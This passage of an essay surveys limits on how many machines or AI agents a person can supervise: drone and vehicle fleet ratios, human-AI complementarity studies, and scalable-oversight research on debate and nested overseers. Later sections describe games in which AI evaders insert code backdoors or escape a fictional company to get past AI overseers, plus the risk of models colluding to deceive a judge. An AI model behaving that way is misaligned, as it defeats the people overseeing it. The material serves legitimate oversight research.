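The pilots' answers to questions about drone status, such as how many drones had stopped and why, were already much worse at ten drones than at five. Someone who judged the fleet by its output would not have noticed this decline, because the bottom row, which multiplies the row above it by the size of the fleet, looks best at 15 drones. With the largest fleet, several pilots switched to leaving most drones to the autopilot and responding to alerts.

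Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 drones as an upper bound and 5 to 10 as the practical range. Even that range seems high for noticing faults, given how far awareness had fallen by ten drones. One licensed pilot said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". Six pilots who varied widely are too few to locate the limit precisely. The fall in output per drone at 15 drones is also hard to interpret, because there were only 532 points to inspect and the fleet was running out of work.

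### One operator and 174 vehicles

In some demonstrations, one person has controlled far more than ten machines. In November 2021, Taranta and colleagues at the defence company Northrop Grumman had one user control 84 aerial and 90 ground vehicles at a military exercise. The user could, for example, draw an area on a map and order an overhead scan. The software would then divide the area into regions and assign vehicles to them, so the user did not have to direct the vehicles one by one.

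One command to a group takes about as long as one command to a single robot, so the interaction time per robot becomes very short and fan-out becomes very high. Yet the ratio of 174 to 1 measures how many vehicles could carry out one person's orders, not how many that person understood. The operator also had a lot of help, because the team divided its work into five roles, including a commander who planned the mission, an engineer who monitored the health of individual vehicles and field staff who recovered them. Taranta and colleagues report that each role came to match the amount of responsibility one person could handle without being overloaded. The ratio therefore leaves out people who did much of the supervision.

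In an online game by Becker and colleagues, players steered up to 500 simulated robots to push objects through a maze or build a small pyramid. All the robots received the same command, such as "move left", so players had no more buttons to press with 500 robots than with one.

Players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread finished the game faster than those who saw all 100 robots. This suggests that summaries can help an overloaded operator steer a swarm. But a summary could hide a problem from a supervisor, because one robot stuck behind a wall barely changes the average. Although a stray robot did little harm in this game, an operator who must find one faulty machine among a hundred would need a display that highlights it.

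### Driverless cars

Driverless-car companies offer figures from daily operation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 human remote-assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. Not every vehicle is on the road at once. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If a car averages 20 miles an hour while driving, roughly 1,200 are moving at a typical moment, or about 17 per person.

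Neither figure is a supervision ratio, because Waymo's assistants, by the company's account, do not continuously monitor any vehicle. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool of assistants, and one of them replies with information or a suggested path, which the driving software can reject. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the exchange usually lasts seconds, and the software resolves most requests before anyone replies. Assistants therefore see only the situations that the software flags as uncertain. If it misreads a road with high confidence, it may send no request at all. Preventing such errors depends on the driving software and the engineers who test it.

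Other companies reveal less. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) sent seven companies in the United States 14 questions about remote assistance and asked for internal policies on matters such as the ratio of operators to vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied without giving a ratio, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Tesla. Some cited trade secrets. Senator Markey's office criticized a "stunning lack of transparency" and a patchwork of safety practices.

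Even if every company published a ratio, the ratios would be hard to compare because the jobs differ. Aurora's specialists can only advise a truck, while Tesla's can, as a last resort, drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, and a person can drive only one car at a time. The work also changes over time. Motional told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent, because its cars have become better at getting around them. If the remaining requests are harder, each may take longer, and the number of vehicles per person could fall even as the cars improve. To calculate fan-out for any of these fleets, an outsider would need to know how often a vehicle requests help and how long each request takes. Waymo keeps detailed figures on how often its cars request help but did not give them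 to the senator.

### AI agents

There is much less evidence about AI agents. The investor Tunguz writes that he can barely manage four at once. The agents ask for clarification and permission, a task may take thirty seconds or thirty minutes, and he loses track of which agent is doing what. He reports that very productive software engineers manage 10 to 15 by specifying each task in detail, waiting for all the results and then reviewing them. They throw away half the work and redo it with better instructions.

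These are anecdotes about productivity. An engineer who runs 12 agents and discards half their output gets about six agents' worth of usable work per round. The high discard rate could mean the engineer is checking carefully. It could also mean obvious failures are so common that they take up most of the engineer's attention, leaving little for subtle faults in the half the engineer keeps. Finding out which is true would require a test with planted faults.

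The number of agents a company runs is even weaker evidence of how many one person can supervise. The OpenAI team merged about 14 changes per working day, or two to five per engineer as the team's size changed, but other agents did almost all of the review, so these figures don't show how much work the engineers could supervise themselves. A company can start as many agents as its computers can run, whether or not anyone supervises them, so the number it starts measures its computing capacity.

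Tunguz suggests that the number of agents per person may become a vanity metric, and he asks whether someone could manage an agent that manages other agents. A person with 5 managing agents, each in charge of 20 others, would have a nominal fan-out of 105 but would see the work of the lower 100 mainly through the reports of the 5. As with the swarm, the count includes every machine that carries out the person's orders, even if the person could not notice a fault in it.

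### Why a headcount does not measure complexity

Fan-out treats machines as separate jobs that the operator handles in turn. According to Taranta and colleagues, an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when the robots work independently, but can grow faster when they must coordinate. For example, when two robots push a box by its corners, the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. Neither robot can be left alone for long, although each might have a long neglect time in an open field.

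The number of machines a person supervises is an incomplete measure of workload because it leaves out how the machines' actions interact. Twelve aircraft on separate courses may need less attention than four converging on one point. With software agents, these interactions are harder to see. If twelve agents work on twelve unrelated programs, a reviewer has twelve things to check. If they all work on one program, there are also 66 pairs of changes that might conflict. For example, one agent might change how the program stores customer numbers while another writes a billing routine that expects the old format. Each change can pass its own review, and the fault appears only when someone considers the two together.

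Machines can also need help all at once. In the FleetScape calculation, one pilot can comfortably handle ten drones because their problems arise at different times. If all ten lost their position together, the pilot would need 38 seconds for each, and the last would wait nearly six minutes in a seven-minute mission. Xu and colleagues' estimate uses average rates, so it doesn't account for such delays.

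A shared pool of staff handles scattered requests well but not a sudden surge. In a hypothetical example, 70 assistants support 3,000 cars, each car needs help once an hour, and each request takes 20 seconds. On average, only 17 assistants are busy. If a power cut then turns off a city's traffic lights and 500 cars need help at the same moment, the last of them wait 140 seconds before anyone starts to help. Cars that run the same software are likely to need help in the same situations, so a ratio of cars to assistants that works on an ordinary day may leave too few assistants when many cars need help at once.

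The wait for a supervisor matters less if the machine can stop safely in the meantime. Aurora says a truck that gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling, because a person can deal with the fault later. The same is true of a coding agent that pauses until someone approves its change. But an agent that keeps acting on a live payment system needs a prompt response, so one person may have trouble supervising even two such agents.

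## Does AI help people catch faults they would otherwise miss?

Researchers can measure how many faults a supervisor notices, with and without AI, by setting questions whose answers they already know. They then compare three scores: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's help. The questions might ask whether a sentence is true or whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Counting the machines a person supervises does not measure how many of their faults the person notices.

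People with AI help may do better than people without it, but still no better than the AI alone. Suppose people alone get 60 percent of the questions right, the AI alone gets 80 percent, and people with AI help get 72 percent. The help raises people's score by 12 points, but they still score 8 points below the AI. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

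AI assistance raises the limit on how complex a system a team can safely supervise if it helps people catch more faults, whether or not they do better than the AI. But an organisation whose reviewers do worse than its AI has a reason to drop them, which would leave nobody to notice when the AI is wrong.

### An early success

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported a clear case of complementarity in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers pick a task on which the AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then do the task with help from the AI but not the experts, much as a supervisor might have to rely on an AI that knows more than they do. Afterwards, the researchers use the experts or an answer key to judge how well the participants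 did.

Participants discussed 100 multiple-choice questions with an AI assistant. One group had exam questions, many on specialist subjects. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
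| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pairs beat the AI by about 10 points on both tasks. However, each column includes four people, because the researchers dropped one participant from each group who had beaten the AI unaided. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which a real supervisor can't do. They were overconfident too. On 84 exam questions, the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, but only 81 percent of those answers were right.

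It is also unclear how much the participants were really supervising. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant about an exam question were less likely to get it right. They suspect a simple strategy: answer if you know, and otherwise accept what the AI tells you. (Longer conversations may also just be a sign of harder questions.)

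People who defer to an AI only when they don't know the answer can make large gains without finding a mistake in its reasoning. Suppose someone knows 40 percent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of 55 percent. The AI gets 60 percent right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. By deferring whenever they don't know, the person scores 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 percent, which is 16 points better than the AI. If a newer AI gets 95 percent right, the person scores 97 percent, which is only 2 points better than the AI.

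### Beating the person but not the AI

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, using questions about law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language) that few participants could answer from memory. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after talking to an AI. The AI answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 percent to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting the AI's answer every time.

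A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), summarised by Recchia and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The AI could still have helped them. If a person scores 60 percent alone and the AI scores 80, a joint score of 72 is worse than the AI's but better than the person's. Pairs tended to beat both members when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. They also did worse than their better member on decisions, but better on creating content. Supervision consists largely of deciding whether to accept something, so the result for decisions is probably more relevant. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss, and nearly all the AI systems in the meta-analysis were much weaker than current ones.

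People have less to add when the AI is stronger. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, and recruited more than 420 people without specialist training. On the 952 questions they used to test combined judgements, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 68.9 percent, while a majority vote of people scored 49.9 percent.

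The researchers combined the AI's and the people's answers by using the AI's answer unless its confidence was low, in which case the people's answer could replace it. The best version scored 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions in 952. A gain that small could easily be luck, and the researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5 percent chance of detecting it.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the items. Choosing whichever of the two was right on each item would therefore have given about 78 percent accuracy, but nobody knew which to choose. In the deception tests, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A supervisor who checks only where the AI's confidence is low will miss the faults where it is wrong with high confidence.

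### Help can reduce the number of corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for tasks with more room for people to contribute. They chose eight datasets that were difficult for AI and relevant to safety, with 3,957 items in all, and collected judgements from 416 people. Three people judged each item, and the most common answer counted as the group's. Their results for unaided people and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, divide the items as follows:

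| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People scored 62.5 percent and Sonnet 65.3 percent, but they didn't always fail on the same items. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have scored 78 percent. The top right cell matters most for supervision because it shows the AI errors that people could correct.

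People corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors when they had AI help. In one condition, they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence so that people would not simply pick its top answer. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 percent without help to 61.7 percent with it. But on the roughly 1,370 items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent, or from about 500 correct answers to about 280. People with help made up most of this loss by agreeing with Sonnet more often when it was right.

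The other form of help split each task into smaller ones, and Gemini, a Google model, filled in most of the answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 percent, but accuracy in cases where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have concluded that this help was working.

In one of the datasets, reviewers judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They recognised 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans unaided, 81.2 percent with the candidate answers and 84.9 percent with the split tasks. If a team's standard is to catch 85 percent of unsafe plans, these plans are within its ceiling without assistance but above it with either kind. The assisted reviewers did raise fewer false alarms about safe plans.

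Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused the differences. The effects also varied by test. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a test of bias and fairness, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on a factual test where the assistant could not search the web.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, while the AI alone scored 37.7 percent. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. They improved by only 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly, which could be due to chance.

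### Evidence misleads less than a verdict

People might do better if the AI gave them material for their own judgement instead of an answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by asking people whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI checker that searched the web was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of unaided people.

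Unaided people judged every sentence, but the researchers used these human judgments in place of the AI's only for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. People were right on 71.3 percent of these and the AI on 60.5 percent. These sentences made up 14.6 percent of the set, so using the human judgments raised overall accuracy by 10.8 × 0.146 = 1.6 points, to 89.3 percent. Unlike in Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's confidence here was a fairly good guide to when it was wrong.

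Separate groups then judged the difficult sentences, each seeing different parts of the AI's work. The table shows how often individuals were right.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Opposing cases for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

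Only the search results with quoted evidence both helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The full explanation helped most when the AI was right, but it also persuaded people to accept the AI's mistakes. The opposing cases were a simple form of debate, and participants may have ignored them. Evidence probably did better than verdicts because a quotation from a web page can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

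When people were given evidence, their majority vote on the difficult sentences reached 84.5 percent, and the combined system scored 91.3 percent, up from 89.3 percent with unaided judgements. This is one of the better demonstrations of complementarity with an AI that outperforms people. But practice may account for part of the improvement, because the unaided judgements came from an earlier round and many of the same people could take part in both.

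In a later round, unaided individuals averaged 82.7 percent accuracy on the whole set, up from 75.1 in the first. Showing people the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. Combining unaided people's answers with the AI's still gave 90.3 percent. So an organisation can't assume that the result of testing an assistant on new reviewers will hold for experienced ones.

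### Looking for agreement

People don't always use evidence well, even when they find it themselves. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, 106 freelancers saw an AI's answer to each of 48 difficult questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions. Afterwards, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Offering some of them a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

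The researchers attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can act alongside it. Suppose an AI's legal argument contains five claims, of which four are true and the fifth, which decides the case, is false. A reader who confirms the four true claims may feel surer of the conclusion, although none of them bears on the mistake.

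Half of the freelancers also received AI-written research questions that might have exposed the AI's errors. They got 73 percent right, and the rest got 74 percent. Poor questions were part of the reason, since experts judged only about 40 percent of them likely to guide a non-expert well. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI output and also averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants. Results from ten people outside the randomised experiment are weak evidence, but they suggest that individual skill may matter more than this kind of help.

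In 72 conversations in the first experiment, the participant ended up right although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI had switched to the right answer by itself. In 40, the participant caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. People who had first read arguments for both answers also did better on questions the AI got wrong. This is real fault-finding, but much of it relied on the AI being inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues point out that it would probably fail against a model that made consistent mistakes or was good at deceiving people.

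### A second AI may make the same mistakes

A team could have a second AI check the first and call on people only when the two disagree. How well this works depends on how often both AIs are wrong about the same thing. Shi and colleagues measured this with a correlation that is 0 when two sources' errors are unrelated and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, although they come from different companies, and 0.41 between people and the models.

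If two sources are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation φ, then

P(both wrong) = p² + φp(1 − p)

If two AIs are each wrong 35 percent of the time, close to the rates in that study, and their errors are unrelated, both would be wrong on 12 percent of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.60, both would be wrong on 26 percent. The second AI would then be wrong on 74 percent of the first AI's mistakes, instead of 35 percent. A group of people with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.41 with the first AI's, would be wrong on 62 percent of those mistakes. The people could therefore correct 38 percent of the first AI's mistakes, while the second AI could correct only 26 percent.

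These correlations may overstate the problem for ordinary work, because the researchers chose datasets that are hard for AI. Models can get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard for everyone, without sharing a particular weakness. The models were also answering questions independently, and an AI that has to look for faults in a finished answer might notice more. Still, a team can't multiply two AI reviewers' error rates to find the share of faults both will miss unless their misses are unrelated. If each misses 10 percent of faults, both would miss the same 1 percent if their misses were unrelated, but 6.4 percent at a correlation of 0.60.

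The same reasoning applies to people who have already seen the AI's answer. A reviewer who adopts the AI's mistakes is less useful as an independent check, even if their average accuracy has gone up.

### Flaws that people can confirm

AI assistance has the best chance of raising the limit in software, because an engineer can often confirm a reported flaw by running a test. Old, widely used programs are particularly informative. If an AI finds a serious flaw in code that experts have reviewed for years, and the maintainers confirm it, the AI has helped people catch a fault they had missed.

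A count of such discoveries can mislead because it leaves out the work of checking false alarms. Suppose two AI tools each find 50 real flaws in a program, but one also raises 50 false alarms and the other 4,950. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each report, checking everything takes 50 hours with the first tool and 2,500 with the second. A team with only 50 hours would confirm all 50 flaws with the first tool but, on average, only one with the second. The second tool could even reduce the number of flaws the team fixes if checking its reports takes time away from other work.

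A count of confirmed flaws also leaves out the flaws nobody has found. Fifty discoveries could be most of the serious flaws in a program or a small fraction of them, and the limit on what people can safely supervise depends on that fraction. How hard people had looked before also matters. An AI that spends thousands of hours on a neglected program may find flaws that a human expert would have found in the same time. In that case, its advantage is that its time costs less, which would still help a team short of staff hours.

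Pairing people with an AI that finds flaws also does not guarantee that they will do better together than either would alone. Jain and colleagues cite work on CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in AI-written code. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone.

### Checking what an agent did

Supervising an agent means judging a long series of actions, not just its final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an AI agent operates a web browser and records its steps in a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

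In the first study, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

The second study compared ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised 39 percent of the wrong outputs when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably, but a reasonable approach can keep them from noticing a step that the agent carried out badly.

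The researchers then built a display that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four outputs with the original trace and four with the new display, and half the outputs were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the accuracies and averages in the paper.

| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
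| Wrong outputs caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught no additional errors with the new display. The small rise in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. People caught errors about 15 percent faster, which could let a reviewer check more outputs in a day. But they were also more confident when they were wrong, perhaps because the display put a green check mark next to each requirement the agent assessed as met. That confidence could cancel the benefit of the speed if it leads people to skip a second look. With 12 participants, these estimates are all imprecise.

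Breaking the work into smaller pieces might help people check longer traces, but the pieces can leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide each question into an average of about nine subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell to zero on all three deception datasets. For example, when asked to assess a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people never saw that question.

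This difficulty is worse in large systems, because some of their faults, like the clash between two coding agents over the format of customer numbers, are not in any one part. The experiments on assisted judgement mostly use separate questions with answers that someone can look up, so they cannot show whether AI helps people find faults of this kind. The experiments also contain far more errors than most supervisors encounter. A participant who knows that the AI is wrong a quarter of the time has much more reason to keep looking than an engineer whose last 500 approvals caused no trouble.

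## How far can assistance stretch as the supervised system gets stronger?

An assistant that helps people catch faults in today's AI systems may be of little use with next year's stronger ones. The experiments on assisted judgement mostly tested one generation of models, so they can't show how fast the benefit declines as systems get stronger. Some researchers have measured how often a weaker AI catches a stronger one. Others have worked out what a judge of limited ability could learn, in principle, from AI advisers with far more knowledge.

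### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an evader that tries to get past it. AI models play both roles. Each model has one score as an overseer and another as an evader, on the Elo scale that chess players use, where only the difference between two scores matters:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

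Here d is the evader's score minus the overseer's. With equal scores, each side wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11 of its games, or about 9 percent. At 800 points behind, it wins about 1 percent.

These scores describe skill at one game. To find out how oversight changes as AI improves in general, the researchers compared them with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They link the two with a line in three parts. The score stays flat while a model's general ability is too low for it to play the game at all, then rises in a straight line, and finally levels off when there is nothing left to improve. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. When models wrote programs to play a simple counting game, their scores roughly followed this shape.

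The slope of the line determines how much a gap in general ability matters. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched when their general ability is equal, and the overseer falls 400 general points behind. If each general point is worth half a point in the game, the overseer is 200 game points behind and wins 24 percent of the time. If each is worth two, the overseer is 800 game points behind and wins 1 percent of the time.

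The flat part at the top could help supervisors. If tight permissions leave an agent only a few ways to cheat, a much stronger agent may be no better at cheating, so an overseer that can catch the weaker agent may also catch stronger ones.

### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues measured these lines in four games and used them to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an evader 400 points stronger in general ability.

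| Game | The overseer's task | Who gained from more general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | Both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs argue opposite sides | Overseers only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both sides, evaders more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Mostly overseers | 9.4% |

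The Debate result looks best, but a judge who tosses a coin would be right 50 percent of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The rates also assume the best number of oversight steps for each game, so the 9.4 percent for Wargames matches the formula's 9 percent only by coincidence.

In Backdoor Code, the evader altered a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong output for one chosen input. Stronger models won more often as evaders, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to fool the overseer than one from a weak model. The steep slope for evaders may therefore reflect programming skill more than skill at deception.

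All four rates are extrapolations, because the models spanned only 274 points of general ability and no pair was 400 points apart. The models also all came from early 2025 or before. The evaders were told to cheat or escape, and their backdoors were simpler than real attacks, which can span many files. In Wargames, a third AI decided whether the escape had succeeded. No people took part as overseers, so the results don't measure the limit for a human team.

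The differences between the games are more informative than the rates. Engels and colleagues recommend arranging oversight so that the overseer has an easier task than the evader when the two are equally able, and benefits more from added ability. Debate came closest to this, although on one of the four sets of questions, more ability hardly helped the judge either.

### Chains of overseers

A weak overseer might be able to supervise a much stronger system indirectly, through nested oversight. A trusted AI checks one slightly stronger than itself, and if the stronger AI passes, it becomes trusted and checks the next. People could then supervise only the first AI in the chain.

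The chain works only if every check succeeds, so the chances multiply. If each of ten levels succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Adding a level narrows the gap at each level but adds another chance to fail. The table shows this tradeoff for a total gap of 800 general points, assuming each general point is worth one game point for both sides.

| Levels | Even game | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
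|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27.0% |

In an even game, extra levels only make oversight worse. When the task favours the overseer, four levels do much better than one, but the chain still fails two times in three. Engels and colleagues applied this reasoning to their own games. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of levels rose as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, two levels were best over a middle range of gaps, but one was best again at larger gaps because the evaders' skill rose faster than the overseers'.

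Multiplying the chances of success assumes the levels are independent, which they may not be. If the same circumstances make every check easy or hard, the levels will tend to succeed or fail together, and the whole chain will succeed more often than the product of the chances. But a system that passes one check with a small hidden flaw may be a worse overseer at the next level, which would make the chain less reliable.

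A developer also has to succeed again with each new generation of AI. If each generation carries a 1 percent risk of losing control permanently, the total risk reaches 50 percent after about 69 generations.

Weaker overseers may also be able to restrain a stronger agent by making it more cautious. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reports that this kept the rate of violations close to a chosen target.

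### What a judge could learn from a debate

The Debate game is a version of the proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which made the better case.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI has written a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge then has to check only which version the company runs, without reading the rest of the change.

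Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to show how far assistance might stretch. They modeled the person as a program that can do only a modest amount of computing. If one adviser supplies a proof, this judge can decide any question in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, even if finding it is very hard. If two advisers debate perfectly, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. PSPACE includes every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the calculation takes an extremely long time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

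Counting prime numbers shows how the judge's work stays small. Suppose an adviser claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge asks it for the count in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to 78,500, at least one must be wrong, and the opponent says which. Each round halves the range, so after about 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some additions and one test instead of a million tests.

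Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that the judge needs to read remarkably little. One adviser writes down the result of every step in a calculation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation is a circuit of s simple operations, the judge has to read at most

log₂ s + 3 bits

where a bit is a single yes-or-no value. That is about 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion, so a calculation a thousand times larger adds only ten bits. If real supervision worked like this, the ceiling on supervisable complexity would hardly matter.

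### When nobody can find the flaw

This result depends on the opponent always finding the wrong step. A dishonest debater can prevent that by splitting an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

A quick test can show that the product of two large primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide its possible factors into ranges, and claim for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can tell that one of these claims is false, but the honest one can't say which, so it loses the debate despite being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem also arose by itself in practical experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. A large program could present a similar difficulty if engineers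 had good reason to think it contained a fault but couldn't say where.

One response, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to make the debater write out the whole argument at a level people can judge. In the paper's example, an AI asked whether caffeine improves learning in college students produces a research plan, justifies it step by step and carries it out. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computing, and the judge still checks only a small part of the argument. The disadvantage is how much the AI has to write. For the software change, it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and some problems have no argument short enough to write out.

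The newer reply, prover-estimator debate, keeps the short arguments and changes the opponent's job. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives each a probability of being true but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover gains points only if it correctly identifies an error in the estimator's probabilities.

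Suppose one of four claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 75 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, but the estimate for that claim is off by only 25 points. If the same thing happens at the next level, the error shrinks to about 6 points. Because the prover can't find the flaw either, it gains little from hiding it.

The protocol also rejects some sound arguments. To win, an honest prover needs an argument whose parts it can answer and whose conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify this dependence with a number ρ. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a chance ρε of changing. In their example, two thirds of studies support a drug. The claim that most studies support it survives if a few turn out to be flawed, and its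 ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be correct has a ρ of 100. Computer programs often resemble this second argument, because one wrong line can make the whole program fail.

The estimator's extra computing also grows very quickly with the number of claims it considers at once. One factor in the bound is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover must split its argument into only a few pieces at a time. The theory is recent and still changing. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

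### Where people and models depart from the theory

Irving and colleagues describe the link to complexity theory as only an analogy. Debate works if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as a question for experiments. In the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, showing people opposing cases made no clear difference to their accuracy.

The proofs assume that the judge is reliable on small claims. People make mistakes even on these, and the debaters influence which claim the judge sees. If people misjudge 1 percent of possible claims, a dishonest debater has a reason to steer the debate towards those claims. The judge could then be wrong much more often than 1 percent of the time.

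A calculation also has a definite right answer and rules for checking each step, whereas the question "Is this change safe?" has neither until somebody decides which harms count and how likely they are allowed to be. The judge must be able to see the evidence too. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody shows the coin.

Debate also requires the debaters to be real opponents. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Even if they don't cooperate, the opponent may miss the same faults as the AI it argues against, just as Sonnet and Gemini often got the same questions wrong. Debate may still be a useful form of assistance, but for these reasons nobody can use the 23-bit result to predict how much a human team could supervise.

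### Oversight as a budget

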